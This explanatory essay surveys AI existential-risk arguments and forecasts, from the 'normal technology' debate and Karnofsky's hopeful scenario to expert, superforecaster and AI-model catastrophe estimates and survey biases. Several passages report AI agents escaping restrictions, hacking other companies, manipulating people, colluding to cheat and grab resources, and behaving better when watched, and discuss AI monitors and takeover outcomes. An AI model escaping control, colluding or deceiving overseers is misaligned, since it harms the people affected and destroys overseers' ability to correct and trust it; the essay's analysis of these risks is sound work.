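Global life expectancy at birth rose from about 51 years for girls and 48 for boys in 1950 to 76 and 71 in 2019. Covid-19 cut it by about two years, but it had recovered by 2023. IHME (2024), a health research institute, expects it to rise by another 4.6 years between 2022 and 2050, even with a warmer climate, with the largest gains where lives are now shortest. People have also become far richer over the past two centuries, and slavery, once legal in much of the world, is now legal nowhere.

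Past technologies did a lot of harm, but people often found ways to reduce it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of computer worms. For a short time, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. Software companies responded by making browsers and operating systems safer, fixing flaws faster and paying people to report them. The American government also corrected a mistake when it lifted its restrictions on encryption software. It had feared that criminals would use the software, but encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

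People made these repairs after the damage was done, while they were still alive and able to change things. Some repairs took far longer. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars only in 2021. A mistake that killed everyone, or gave AI permanent control, would leave nobody able to correct it.

A clean record can't rule out such mistakes either. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But if the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of getting through eighty years without one. Over a century, the same yearly risk would make a nuclear war more likely than not.

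The record is good evidence that people will deal with most of AI's ordinary harms, such as faulty software. It is much weaker evidence that they will avoid permanent loss, especially since economies and armies have needed people throughout the period it covers.

### AI as a normal technology

People have more time to correct mistakes if a technology spreads slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity did. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They offer this as a median outcome, give no probabilities, and don't try to predict what comes after it.

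Their main argument is that a new ability has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Narayanan's slides for a talk with the same title use language models as an example. Developers first had to turn the models into products such as code editors. Individuals then began making simple apps with them. The largest change, software that people tailor completely to their needs, comes last.

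Each stage takes longer where mistakes can do serious harm. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because developers couldn't safely let them learn by trial and error. Even popular tools may have small effects at first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

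If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a company or country would struggle to turn a lead in AI into overwhelming power within months. People would also have decades to notice gradual disempowerment and resist it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the speed of AI adoption depends on the boldest users, not the most cautious. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for sepsis, yet one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. The group expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks the most important users are AI companies, governments and armies. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is ready, so slow adoption by hospitals would not delay superintelligence. The group also doubts that AI will always learn slowly,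 since teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified, in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that their argument does not cover attackers, who can use AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Slow diffusion is therefore a reason to worry less about jobs, but not to worry less about cyberattacks or engineered diseases.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience against those dangers, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals and power companies could use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do, and firms that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous requests. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restricting AI models because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. They admit that resilience requires competent government, and that the American government has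 a poor record of providing it. Resilience also helps least against an attack too large to recover from.

In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said their framework was correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation that will look for early signs of it. The founders expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where progress has been rapid, and open-ended work. When they tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

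That result is only mildly reassuring. AI could greatly speed up research by running well-defined experiments, even if it couldn't write a good paper alone, and models have improved since the test.

The economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. The journalist Derek Thompson considers AI far more dangerous than they do, but he agrees with them about jobs in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). American unemployment was below 5% and growth was average. A paper that Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged. That lag could slow adoption, since someone has to check the work of an agent that is usually right but sometimes badly wrong. A November talk to historians, published by How to Think About Technology (2026),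 described people adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

Their predictions about what AI can do are holding up less well. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. *AI is not normal technology* disputed this and a similar prediction about persuasion. AI systems now forecast about as well as teams of professionals, after being far behind them in 2025. The most alarming incidents of 2026 also began inside AI companies, which can use new models without waiting for customers to adopt them.

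### Would modest effort be enough?

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky argued that humanity might avoid an AI takeover even if it handled the problem badly, an outcome he called "success without dignity". He thought the chance of avoiding a takeover would still be above 10% if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no very surprising discoveries. This claim is modest, but it directly contradicts the view that only a miracle could save humanity.

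In Karnofsky's hopeful story, developers first use fairly simple measures to build AI that is about as capable as a person and reasonably safe. They train some AIs to look for signs of danger in others, provoke bad behaviour so they can correct it, and study what happens inside the models. They then put huge numbers of these safe AIs to work on safety research, computer security and the search for dangerous systems. Misaligned AIs might still appear, but the safe ones would heavily outnumber them. Karnofsky compared poor safety measures to a mosquito net full of holes, which may still prevent malaria.

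He considered three objections. AI might pass human level too quickly, capable AI might be hard to build without dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned AIs might cause a catastrophe even if safe ones outnumbered them. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. But if each had a 40% chance and they were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was right. That wouldn't make a takeover certain, but doubting each objection separately isn't enough to dismiss all three.

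The first objection has a worrying precedent in the board game Go. Bensinger and colleagues point out that within a year, AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. If AI passed through human level as quickly in science and strategy, people would have little time to benefit from safe human-level systems.

Some of the conditions that reassured Karnofsky have since weakened. In 2023, developers trained models mostly on human writing and did very little training that rewarded results. He guessed that this would change for the worse, and it has. Developers now rely heavily on rewarding AI for completing tasks, which can also teach it to cheat in ways they don't notice.

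Even so, many models seemed to have decent values. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably pick what one of Anthropic's models would want after ideal reflection over what a typical person would want. But he was still very worried about future systems.

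The incidents of mid-2026 gave more reason to worry. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents began escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. In July they hacked other companies, and in a similar incident an Anthropic system manipulated people. OpenAI's agents worked together in large groups to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. OpenAI did not begin to publicly explain the events until the end of July, and its first account understated how serious they were.

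An optimist could reply that the world got a clear warning while the harm was still bearable, and that people then reacted, however clumsily. This is roughly what success without dignity would look like. But having AIs monitor one another works only if they don't collude against the people in charge, and these agents had already colluded to cheat.

### Could AI help make AI safe?

Karnofsky's hope that AI will do much of the safety research has become an important part of the plan for controlling superintelligence. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano gave no single current method better than even odds of success. He expected better ways of grading AI's work to help for the next few generations of models, after which the hope is that AI will find the solution.

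Several imperfect safety methods could work better together than any one alone, but they might all fail for the same reason, such as an AI hiding its aims from every test. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher warns that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them, so good behaviour in tests is becoming weaker evidence of how they would behave if nobody could control them. A misaligned AI doing safety research might produce work that looks excellent but leaves a dangerous gap.

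In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise a problem that would remain even if AI made safety research much faster. Dangerous abilities and safeguards won't improve at the same rate, so safeguards will sometimes fall behind. If each new generation of AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving twenty generations is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If only one generation in ten carried that risk, the chance of survival would still fall to 36% after two hundred generations.

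This calculation assumes that later periods of danger are as risky as earlier ones. If the risk started at 5% and AI-assisted research halved it with each generation, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. Karnofsky also thought that safety research might not have to keep up for long. Either a lasting solution or a demonstration of danger that persuaded governments to act could be enough.

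AI could also help people make better decisions. A trusted AI forecaster might convince a government that racing ahead was more dangerous than it had thought. An AI inspector could examine a rival's data centre, report only whether the rival had broken an agreement, and delete everything else it had seen. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, so they would need good alignment first.

Similar systems could present moral arguments that people have missed, though people might not converge on better values as a result. Cappelen and colleagues consider a future in which AI persuades humanity to ban further AI research. But skill at forecasting and negotiation would be just as useful to someone planning a coup.

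### Which ways of surviving end well?

Cappelen and colleagues sort the ways humanity could survive into four "survival stories". By their definition, humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, suffers a drastic and lasting fall in population, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity would still count as surviving if AI ruled the world but left people free in their private lives, so some of the outcomes they call survival would be permanent disempowerment.

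| Survival story | Why AI doesn't destroy humanity | How it could still end badly |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nobody can build AI that is powerful enough | Weaker AI could still help a dictator or make a war worse |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into such AI | The ban could follow a terrible disaster or protect bad rulers |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy people | AI could rule forever, or obey a dictator |
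| Oversight | People can detect and disable dangerous AI | Whoever controls the safeguards could rule everyone else |

The stories work like layers of protection, because humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If f₁ is the chance that the first fails, f₂ the chance that the second fails once the first has failed, and so on, then

P(destruction) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working, the risk that all four fail is about 6%. The risk rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that ruling out a significant risk would take unreasonable confidence. But one dependable layer is enough to keep the risk low. Someone who was 95% sure that alignment would work could expect the other three layers to fail and still put the risk at 5%.

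Cappelen and colleagues set a very low standard for alignment. AI doesn't have to be kind, as long as nothing it wants requires destroying people. It might care only about mathematics, or leave to explore space. In one scenario, AI takes over the Earth and leaves people to live in a kind of wildlife refuge, where they might worship their rulers and have quite good lives. In another, people escape to Mars or live on spaceships that forever flee the AI. The refuge avoids mass death but still counts as a permanent loss. Unless the AI does something very valuable with the rest of the universe, most of the achievable good is lost too.

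A temporary ban could end much better than a lasting one, because people could use the time to make AI safe and think about what they want from it. A ban that lasted thousands of years could become what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation. Cappelen and colleagues note that rulers might also ban more powerful AI just to protect their own position.

They also point out that preventing accidents can make it harder to win support for a ban. In their example, a safeguard stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody is alarmed enough to ban more powerful AI. In 2040, a system that can bypass the safeguard destroys humanity. They want campaigners to use accidents and near misses to argue for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

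Alignment allows the widest range of outcomes, including both the refuge and futures in which AI helps people work out what is worth doing and then do it. Those futures would be the most likely to achieve most of the good that is possible, but they require much better alignment than survival alone does, and power would probably have to remain widely shared.

### What could rapid progress bring?

Forecasters expect rapid AI progress to bring large benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) gives results from the tenth wave of its survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July. The institute asked for forecasts under different levels of AI progress by 2030.

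Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) describe such scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In the slow-progress scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. The best models may already be able to do this. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
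|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 | 85 | 95 |
| Yearly growth in advanced economies in 2050 | About 2% | – | 5% |
| Yearly growth in emerging and developing economies in 2050 | 4.4% | – | Close to 6% |

Rapid progress would therefore prevent more than a million deaths from the three diseases in 2050 alone, compared with slow progress. Superforecasters and the public forecast the same pattern but a smaller gap. Many forecasters doubted that new AI-designed treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep death rates high. Others thought AI could save lives by reducing poverty.

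American life expectancy rose by 13 years from 1946 to 2023, and experts expect it to rise by another 16 by 2100 if progress is rapid. Some point out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live much longer than Americans, so part of the gain would be catching up. Many expect the rich to benefit most.

An economy that grows by 5% a year doubles in about 14 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. Poorer countries would still grow faster than rich ones, but the gap would shrink from about 2.4 percentage points to about 1, so they would catch up more slowly. Some respondents feared that robots would bring factories back to rich countries and take away the jobs that have helped poor countries grow. The median expert gave a one in ten chance that growth in 2050 would be at least 10% in advanced economies and at least 11% in the others.

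People already get a lot out of AI. The institute asked experts and superforecasters how much the average American chatbot user would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. They estimated about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 by 2030 if progress is rapid. The 2030 figure comes to $18,000 a year, close to the $17,530 that a 2019 study found for search engines, though the methods differed. Respondents noted that a small number of heavy users push the average up.

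These forecasts are less radical than the rapid scenario might suggest. Twenty years after AI surpasses people at most tasks, the median expert expects growth of only 5%, and the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected American growth of 3.5%. Both groups seem to think capable AI will spread slowly. If they are wrong, benefits could arrive much faster, but so could unemployment and dangerous concentrations of power.

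A median can also look excellent when disaster is fairly likely. Someone who gave a 20% chance to a catastrophe that killed most people, but expected very long lives otherwise, could still give a median life expectancy of 95. In the previous wave of the same Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050.

### Would flat satisfaction mean flat welfare?

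The same experts expect people to feel hardly any better about their lives. The survey used the Cantril ladder, on which people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). The world average was 5.44 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI progressed, and none was above 6.1. Respondents noted that the 2008 financial crisis, Covid-19 and recent inflation had barely moved the average. Some thought most people would not share in the new wealth, or that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose".

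The ladder leaves out how long people live. *Total Lifetime Wellbeing* (2026) therefore multiplies a country's score by its life expectancy:

lifetime wellbeing = ladder score × life expectancy

If Americans' average score stayed the same while their life expectancy rose from 79 to 95, this measure would rise by 20%. A second version counts only healthy years, so it would rise less if people spent most of the extra years seriously ill. Both versions assume that a year at a score of 8 is worth twice as much as a year at 4, which is convenient but hard to justify.

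Saving lives can even lower the average score. If a rich country and a poor one have 100 people each, with average scores of 7 and 4, the overall average is 5.5. Suppose better medicine then saves 20 people in the poor country and raises its average to 4.2. The overall average falls to 5.47, although nobody is worse off and 20 more people are alive.

People may also judge their lives by a changing standard. If everyone's neighbours live to 95 in good health, the best life people can imagine will probably improve too, and someone with a much better life than their grandparents might still answer 5. The wording of the question adds more uncertainty. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) casts doubt on comparing answers to the Cantril ladder with answers to life satisfaction questions, though people often treat the two as the same.

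The forecast still means something, because people in rich countries usually give higher scores than people in poor ones, so ladder scores do depend on living conditions. If scores barely changed over decades of fast growth, most of the money may have gone to a few people, or the loss of useful work may have cancelled out the gains. In either case, the extra wealth would have improved people's welfare much less than the growth figures suggest.

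High scores would not prove the transition had gone well, either. Ten billion people under permanent AI rule could all place themselves near the top of the ladder, because it measures how they rate their own lives, not whether they have any say over the future.

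## What probabilities do experts give to bad outcomes?

The median expert on one of the main forecasting panels gives AI a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100. In February 2026, the median estimate among a group of AI safety leaders was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The estimates are for different outcomes and come from very different people, so both could be reasonable.

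### Catastrophe and smaller harms

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters also answered under two assumptions about how far AI will have progressed by 2030. The middle row of results below comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

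| Median expert forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The slow scenario, in which AI rarely solves difficult research problems, looks out of date, at least in mathematics. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The lower two rows are therefore more relevant.

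The panel considered a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100 if progress is rapid, and about twelve times as likely by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves people less time to adapt. But some doubted that any disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller ones to frighten governments into acting first. The table doesn't prove that rapid progress would cause all of the extra risk, because forecasters may also have expected fiercer competition between countries in a world with rapid progress.

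Experts gave a 10% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, or 15% if AI progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

The panel considered smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts thought such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31% by then. The forecasters most often expected AI to cause it through errors in critical infrastructure or through cyberattacks.

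The same wave included a question about democracy. China and Russia are the only two of the world's ten largest economies that the Economist Intelligence Unit classifies as authoritarian. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will. The 25% chance is much higher than the 5% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 under the same assumption. But the loss of democracy could be temporary, and might have happened without AI.

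### Would the overall effect be good or bad?

Most experts on the panel expect AI to do more good than harm. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI would have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. Only 42% of the public agreed. But more than two-thirds of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

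As with the panel's forecasts of life expectancy, a positive answer doesn't rule out a fairly high estimate of the chance of disaster.

Forecasters also rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale invented by the writer Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it will matter as much as agriculture, and 11% that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. The scale measures the size of the change, not whether it is good, but these answers suggest that the panel's low catastrophe figures don't come simply from thinking AI will be unimportant.

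Timing probably does keep the 2050 figures low, because an expert who doesn't expect artificial general intelligence until 2050 has little reason to expect it to cause a catastrophe before then. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists, and expected this to happen in 2050, if at all. The panel's definition requires AI to beat most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

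### What AI models forecast

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. It uses the median forecast of four of the most capable models, each from a different model family. On 10 September, the median forecast was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are more than twice the human experts' medians.

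The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If AI improved faster over the following six months than each model had forecast, the forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.7%. The dashboard has a separate question on AI-enabled human disempowerment, so the catastrophe forecasts don't cover a peaceful loss of control that people survive.

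In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models a broader question, the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 88% of the answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

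This agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems because the models learned from many of the same texts, including reports of earlier surveys. 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasters. Adding a hundred more models with similar training would make the median more precise but add little evidence about the future.

Two results are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer gave nearly the same best guesses but higher worst-case estimates. Kauk suggests that capable models might be starting to understand their own abilities, though he thinks shared training data could also explain why newer models agree more closely.

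### The people who worry most

The 25% median comes from a survey of people attending a 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. They estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Only 59 people agreed to share their answers publicly.

The question did not mention AI, so the figure also includes nuclear war, engineered diseases and anything else that could end human control. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to cause and put most of the probability on disasters made possible by new technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Reading the 25% median as the chance of AI takeover would therefore overstate the respondents' estimates.

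People who expected advanced AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in timelines could account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Two people who both expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2033 could still disagree strongly about whether humanity would keep control of it.

In September 2026, several researchers publicly estimated the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade and acknowledged that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports.

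*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes two much higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

A headline that left out that condition could make Williams sound far more pessimistic than he is. Suppose he thought effective regulation had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk from 70% to 10%. His overall estimate would then be 40% (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%).

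These statements are useful evidence that people building the most advanced AI take the risk of extinction seriously, but poor evidence of what researchers in general think. Someone with a 0.1% estimate has little reason to announce it and would probably get less attention if they did.

### Earlier surveys and tournaments

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023. It received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,321 answered the question that Kauk later put to AI models. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

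The large gap between the median and the mean comes from a minority who gave very high numbers. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 90%, the median is 5% but the mean is 13.5%. The median better describes a typical researcher's answer. Someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right has some reason to prefer the mean, since it also gives weight to the pessimists.

In another question, respondents gave probabilities for five categories of long-run effects of AI, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", assuming that AI able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. The worst category gave human extinction as an example, but it could also include a permanent dictatorship or a future of enormous suffering. The median of 5% for that category covers all of these outcomes, though many headlines reported it as the chance of extinction alone.

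About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of those, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Forecasters in a 2022 existential risk tournament gave separate probabilities for mass death and extinction, and explained them in detail. Their estimates depended greatly on which outcome they were forecasting.

| Median forecast by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
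|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters thought mass death several times as likely as extinction. The experts' estimates were about six to eight times the superforecasters'. The experts knew more about AI, but the superforecasters had more practice at turning evidence into accurate probabilities, so it isn't obvious whom to believe.

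A later project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to try to find out why such groups disagree. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. On the simpler question of whether more than 60% of humans will die within a five-year period before 2100, the worried group gave 32% and the sceptics 1%, so the disagreement isn't explained by an unusual definition of existential catastrophe.

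However, the definition of existential catastrophe was unusual. It meant extinction, or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. One reader pointed out that most of the AI takeovers he expected wouldn't count, because the economy would boom and whoever held power would keep some people alive. So a sceptic who gave existential catastrophe a 0.12% chance could still think an AI takeover was much more likely.

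Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates during the project said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Their forecasts therefore depended partly on how they expected other people to react.

Newer surveys of researchers may show more concern. Globaïa's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* reports that their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. But one version of the question had already produced a median of 10% in 2023, so the rise could reflect a change in wording rather than opinion. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.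 This doesn't show how likely they think disaster is, because a researcher might favour a slowdown at a 1% risk or only at 30%.

### Who chooses to answer?

A survey on AI risk attracts people who already find the subject interesting. Organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience nearly the same question that Grace and her team had asked researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% before the event, compared with the researchers' 5%. Slightly different wording and improvements in AI between the two surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who go to an event about existential risk are clearly more worried about it than most.

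The same thing may have happened at the February summit. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people who mostly shared an outlook, given them influential memos to read, and then asked for their opinions. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, but this doesn't address the complaint about who was invited.

Selection bias is less obvious in the 2023 researcher survey. The organisers contacted about 20,000 people, and roughly 15% responded. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that unworried researchers had been less likely to open the survey. If the 15% who replied had an average estimate of 16% and the other 85% would have averaged 2%, the average across everyone contacted would be about 4%.

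The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation to the survey, said the answers may have come disproportionately from junior people, who get less email. It is hard to say which way they would lean.

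AI experts also aren't necessarily experts in AI risk. In one survey, only 21% of AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as power and survival. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. They might become more worried if they studied the arguments, or they may have ignored the arguments because they found the subject unconvincing.

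### Does it matter how the question is asked?

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and job losses (7%) were more common answers. Of the 4,260 researchers in the study, 87% thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

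O'Donovan and colleagues take this as evidence that researchers see AI as a normal technology. They also criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and for giving them no other way to describe their concerns. These are fair criticisms of surveys that ask only about extinction.

But the 3% measures what researchers worry about most, not how likely they think extinction is, so it doesn't contradict a median of 5%. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily worry most about misinformation, which they see every day. The survey also had separate categories for loss of control (4%) and concentrated power (4%), although either could lead to a permanent loss. Its response rate was even lower than that of the 2023 survey. Fewer than 8% of the people emailed started the questionnaire, and only about 5% finished it, all before the alarming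 incidents of 2026.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. They told Scientific American that such surveys distract from careful analysis or from more urgent harms. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask what researchers believe about existential risk.

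Her organisation, AI Impacts, defends the result in its *FAQ* by pointing out that it asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways. Three gave a median of 5% and one gave 10%. This is good evidence that the 5% didn't depend on one particular wording. The 10% is odd, though, because that question asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, which can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. Naming a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine.

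Other changes in wording have much larger effects. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median forecast for a 50% chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the median was 2116, 69 years later, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

The format of the answer can matter even more for small probabilities. In one study, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second. Probably neither group had a precise probability in mind. Many people write 5% when they mean "unlikely", which would make even sincere answers hard to interpret.

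### When a vote share became a probability

An error in the panel's first report, in 2025, shows how easily people can misread forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress, but the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

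The probability an expert gives a scenario is different from the share of the panel they expect to vote for it. An expert might be 60% confident that progress will be moderate and expect nearly everyone to agree if it is. But even an expert who was certain about what AI would be able to do might predict a split vote, because they expected the panel to disagree about what counts as rapid. We therefore can't work out an expert's probability from the predicted vote alone. The discussion below *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected the report after critics pointed this out.

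The error doesn't affect the 2026 forecasts of catastrophe, because respondents gave those probabilities directly. It would affect any attempt to combine them with the earlier figure. For example, multiplying the 10% risk under rapid progress by a supposed 23% chance of rapid progress would give a precise-looking number with no clear meaning.

Organisations can also misreport each other's figures. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its dashboard, it described Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, but the quote in Axios did not mention extinction.

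### Nobody has a track record on this

Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that were resolved within months or a few years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that they kept performing well on such questions over several years. AI models have caught up with them on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. Neither result shows that anyone can predict an unprecedented event decades ahead.

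Even waiting until 2100 would settle surprisingly little. Suppose someone considers the worried group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% equally credible, and no existential catastrophe happens. The sceptics expected this result with a probability of 99.88% and the worried group with a probability of 80%. The chance that the sceptics had the better estimate would rise only from 50% to

0.9988 / (0.9988 + 0.80) ≈ 56%

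If the catastrophe did happen, probably nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

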